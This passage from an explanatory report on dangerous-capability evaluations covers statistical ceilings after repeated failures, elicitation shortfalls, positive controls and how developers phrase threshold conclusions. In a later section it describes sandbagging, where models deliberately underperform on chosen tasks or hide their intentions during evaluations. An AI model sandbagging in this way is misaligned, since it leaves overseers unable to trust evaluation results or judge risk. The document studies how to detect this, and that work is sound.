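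The bound applies only while the model and its environment stay the same, so developers have to repeat the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. Repeating the evaluation no longer works if they publish the weights, because they can't withdraw the model when a better method appears, and no red team can represent the entire research community. Developers can also leave a safety margin to allow for imperfect elicitation.

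Both sides accept that failures alone do not give an upper bound, and that failures combined with a true premise about elicitation do. They disagree about how well evaluators can support that premise. Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger case when the concern is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester found. For misuse, the premise depends on how the people, time and tools available to evaluators compare with those available to misusers, and evaluators can collect evidence about all of these.

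Some claims that a capability is absent don't depend on elicitation. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio. But this kind of argument rarely works for agents, which may be able to obtain tools they weren't given.

A chain makes it harder to compare evaluators with attackers. The evaluators may do more work in total, but an attacker can put all available effort into the target task. In the earlier example of ten tasks, only 11 of the chain's 150 elicitation steps went to the last task. A developer who cites a red team's total effort should therefore also state how much of it went into the target task, even if the amount is zero because the task is too dangerous to run.

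### Sixty failures and a possible shortfall

Suppose evaluators run the last task in a chain 60 times and the model always fails. If its true success rate with these settings is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 4.9%.

However, p is the success rate with the settings the evaluators found, and better settings within the budget might raise it. The ceiling is therefore 4.9% plus the largest shortfall they can't exclude. In the earlier recursion, the limit on the distance from the best settings was 0.14 for a contraction factor of 0.5 and 1.1 for a factor of 0.9. If one unit of distance can lower the success rate by up to 100 percentage points, the first limit allows a shortfall of up to 14 points, which gives a ceiling of about 19%. The second allows up to 110 points,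 so the evaluators can't conclude anything. With the 50 points per unit used earlier, the largest possible shortfalls are 7 and 55 points.

| Largest possible shortfall | Ceiling after 60 failures | Ceiling after 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 7 points | 12% | 8% |
| 14 points | 19% | 15% |
| 55 points | 60% | 56% |
| 110 points | none | none |

Using five times as many runs lowers the ceiling only from 19% to 15%, because extra runs don't reduce the shortfall. Beyond a certain point, evaluators would do better to use those runs to compare prompts or for a cold start.

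A ceiling of 19% is low enough to support the claim that the model succeeds in at most 20% of attempts, but not the claim that it succeeds in at most 10%. If the model would become dangerous only at a success rate of 50%, the evaluators could tolerate a shortfall of up to 45 points. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds partly because attackers may know elicitation methods that evaluators do not.

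For rare successes, a relative bound is more useful than an absolute one. If the evaluators could show that their settings reach at least half of the best possible success rate, the ceiling on that best rate after 60 failures would be 9.7%. But the first test of GPT-4 Turbo reached only about a fourteenth of the later rate, and a factor that large would raise the ceiling to 69%.

The calculation also assumes that the 60 runs are independent samples of whatever the claim covers. Sixty runs of one task support a claim only about that task. If the evaluators instead run 12 tasks five times each, and the model either always or never solves a given task, they have only 12 independent results. The ceiling on the share of such tasks the model can solve is then 22%, even without a shortfall.

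These ceilings all apply to a single attempt. If the model succeeded 4.9% of the time and attempts were independent, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Anyone claiming that a capability is absent therefore has to state how many attempts the claim covers. The clean-sheet bounds allow this calculation for tasks with milestones, provided the transport assumption holds.

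### Ten assumptions at once

The 95% confidence in the 4.9% figure accounts only for chance variation in the 60 runs. The bound on the shortfall depends on assumptions about each link, for example that the best settings moved by no more than 0.1 and that elicitation started inside the basin. Goemans and colleagues treat the claims in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later work could assign them probabilities and carry these through the argument.

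Small doubts about individual assumptions can add up to a large doubt about a long chain. Suppose a chain has ten links, each link needs one assumption, and the evaluators are 95% confident in each. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 50%, so the evaluators' confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. If the assumptions are independent, that confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole chain, the evaluators would need 99.5% confidence in each assumption.

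A joint confidence of 50% means that the argument might have a false premise. Even if it does, the model might still lack the capability, so the figure does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of having it.

The calculation also overstates the error from early links if errors contract. With a contraction factor of 0.5, an extra drift of 0.2 at the second of ten links would add only about 0.0004 to the bound on the final error. The same drift at the last link would add 0.1. Evaluators should therefore check the last few links most carefully, but they can't ignore the early ones, because a single large drift could move the starting point out of the basin.

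Evaluators can avoid most of these assumptions by also running a cold start on the last task and keeping the better result. They then need to bound only how far the cold start falls short. If they have 95% confidence in each of three assumptions, such as those about the cold start, the proxy task and the deployment, they can be at least 85% confident that all three hold.

### Testing the chain on capable models

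Laboratories check a chemical test by trying it on samples they know contain the substance. Evaluators could check a chain the same way, by applying it to models they know have the capability, called positive controls. These controls should get the same elicitation budget as the model under evaluation. The people doing the elicitation shouldn't know which models are controls, because they might search harder if they knew there was something to find.

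Suppose the evaluators count a capability as detected if a control succeeds at least once in its 60 final runs, and they detect it in all 30 controls. If the sensitivity, which is the chance of detecting a capability that is present, were 90%, they would have about a 4% chance of detecting it in all 30. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least about 90%. If they missed two of the 30, this lower limit would be about 80%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, they would need 59 controls without a miss.

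The result applies only to cases like those tested. If the 30 controls came from three families of models, and all the models in a family always gave the same result, the evaluators would effectively have only three cases, and the lower limit would be 37%. The controls should also have about the level of capability that the claim says the model lacks. If poor elicitation lowered success rates by 14 percentage points, a control that could succeed 90% of the time would still succeed 76% of the time, and the evaluators would almost certainly detect its capability. A control that could succeed 15% of the time would succeed only 1% of the time, and evaluators using 60 runs would detect its capability less than half the time.

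Evaluators can also use controls to replace the theoretical bound on the shortfall with a measured one. If they know a control's best score, they can subtract the score the chain obtained to get that control's shortfall. With about 95% confidence, the largest shortfall among 30 controls is at least as large as the shortfall of 90% of similar models. This method doesn't require a distance between prompts or an estimate of the contraction factor, but running 30 controls through a whole chain would take a lot of work unless the elicitation were automatic.

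Suitable controls are hard to find. Evaluators could use models with abilities locked behind a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*, or older models whose abilities were discovered after the first tests. If they used GPT-4 Turbo, they would have to test it without the scaffold that later succeeded.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* recommends a similar stress test. Deliberately hidden abilities may be unrepresentative, but trying several kinds of artificial underperformance would largely address this concern. A more basic limit is that controls exist only for abilities someone has already observed, so they can't show that evaluators would recognise the first model with a new capability or find a strategy no one has thought of.

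Even a chain with good sensitivity leaves some doubt that a capability is absent if evaluators thought it likely before testing. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and evaluators initially gave the model a 50% chance of having the capability. Sixty failures would lower this probability to about 9%. If they had started at 90%, perhaps because a slightly weaker model from the same developer had almost succeeded, the same failures would lower it only to about 47%.

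All of these methods also assume that the model is trying to succeed. Goemans and colleagues treat deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, as a separate way for elicitation to fail, though they thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to underperform on chosen tasks kept their performance on others. A model's good scores on the first nine tasks in a chain therefore don't prove that it is trying on the tenth. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes using a model to check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. Such a check can find underperformance that shows in the transcript, but it is less reliable if the model hides its intentions.

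### How developers word their conclusions

Developers usually compare a model with a threshold described in words, such as the ability to replace a rare kind of expert, and rarely state a ceiling on a success rate. The most recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It also reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities for cyberattacks.

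These statements make different claims. "No indication" describes the result of a search, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find something. A conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold is an absence claim and needs all the premises described above. A developer can avoid having to show absence by treating the model as if it had the capability. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes that Claude Mythos 5.1 does and applies the corresponding safeguards. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which requires different evidence.

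Anthropic bases its CB-2 conclusion for Opus 5.5 partly on a comparison with a related model, Mythos 5.1. It found only modest differences between the two, and no improvement in several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 included poor strategic judgement, a lack of novel ideas, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of these might depend on elicitation. For example, a scaffold that checks the model's work could reduce the mistakes, though it might do less for the lack of ideas.

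Anthropic made similar comparisons earlier in the year. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable existing model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the new model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the second card, finds it sensible to conclude that if a model did not reach certain thresholds, a later model of roughly similar ability does not reach them either. But the review objects that the models now score near the maximum on the autonomy tests, which leaves Anthropic to rely on impressions.

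Outside evaluators have reasoned similarly. In late 2025, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it had already found that small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose the risks in question. It also measured the new model's time horizon, so it could check its earlier judgement against new data. But such measurements can be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon depended heavily on METR's scoring choices.

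These comparisons form chains of models instead of tasks, and small differences can add up along them. Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, and modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Suppose each model in a series of five scored 4 points higher than the one before, and evaluators could detect only differences of 5 points or more. They would see no clear change in any comparison, although the last model would score 16 points above the first. Anthropic reduces this risk by rerunning many tests on each model. But for models that don't advance the capability frontier, it may omit expensive studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Developers could also compare each new model with the last one that went through the full set of studies.

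The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi argues that the new description of the novel-weapons threshold is strictly harder to meet, because a model must now be able to replace scarce experts and not just significantly help an attacker. Two models that have "not reached the threshold" may therefore have been judged against different thresholds.

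The *Risk Report* is closer to a safety case than the system cards are. In it, Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

External testing can support a threshold claim without verifying it. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR states that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, which is accurate but modest.

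Developers disclose some of the evidence they take from related tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes biologists working with the model on resistance to engineered pathogens, a beneficial task that uses some of the same skills as weapons work. It also says that several scores come from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. In its summaries of the risk findings for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, however, Anthropic doesn't give a bound on the shortfall or state whether any prompts or scaffolds came from other tasks, so readers can't use the summaries to calculate a ceiling like the 19% in the example.
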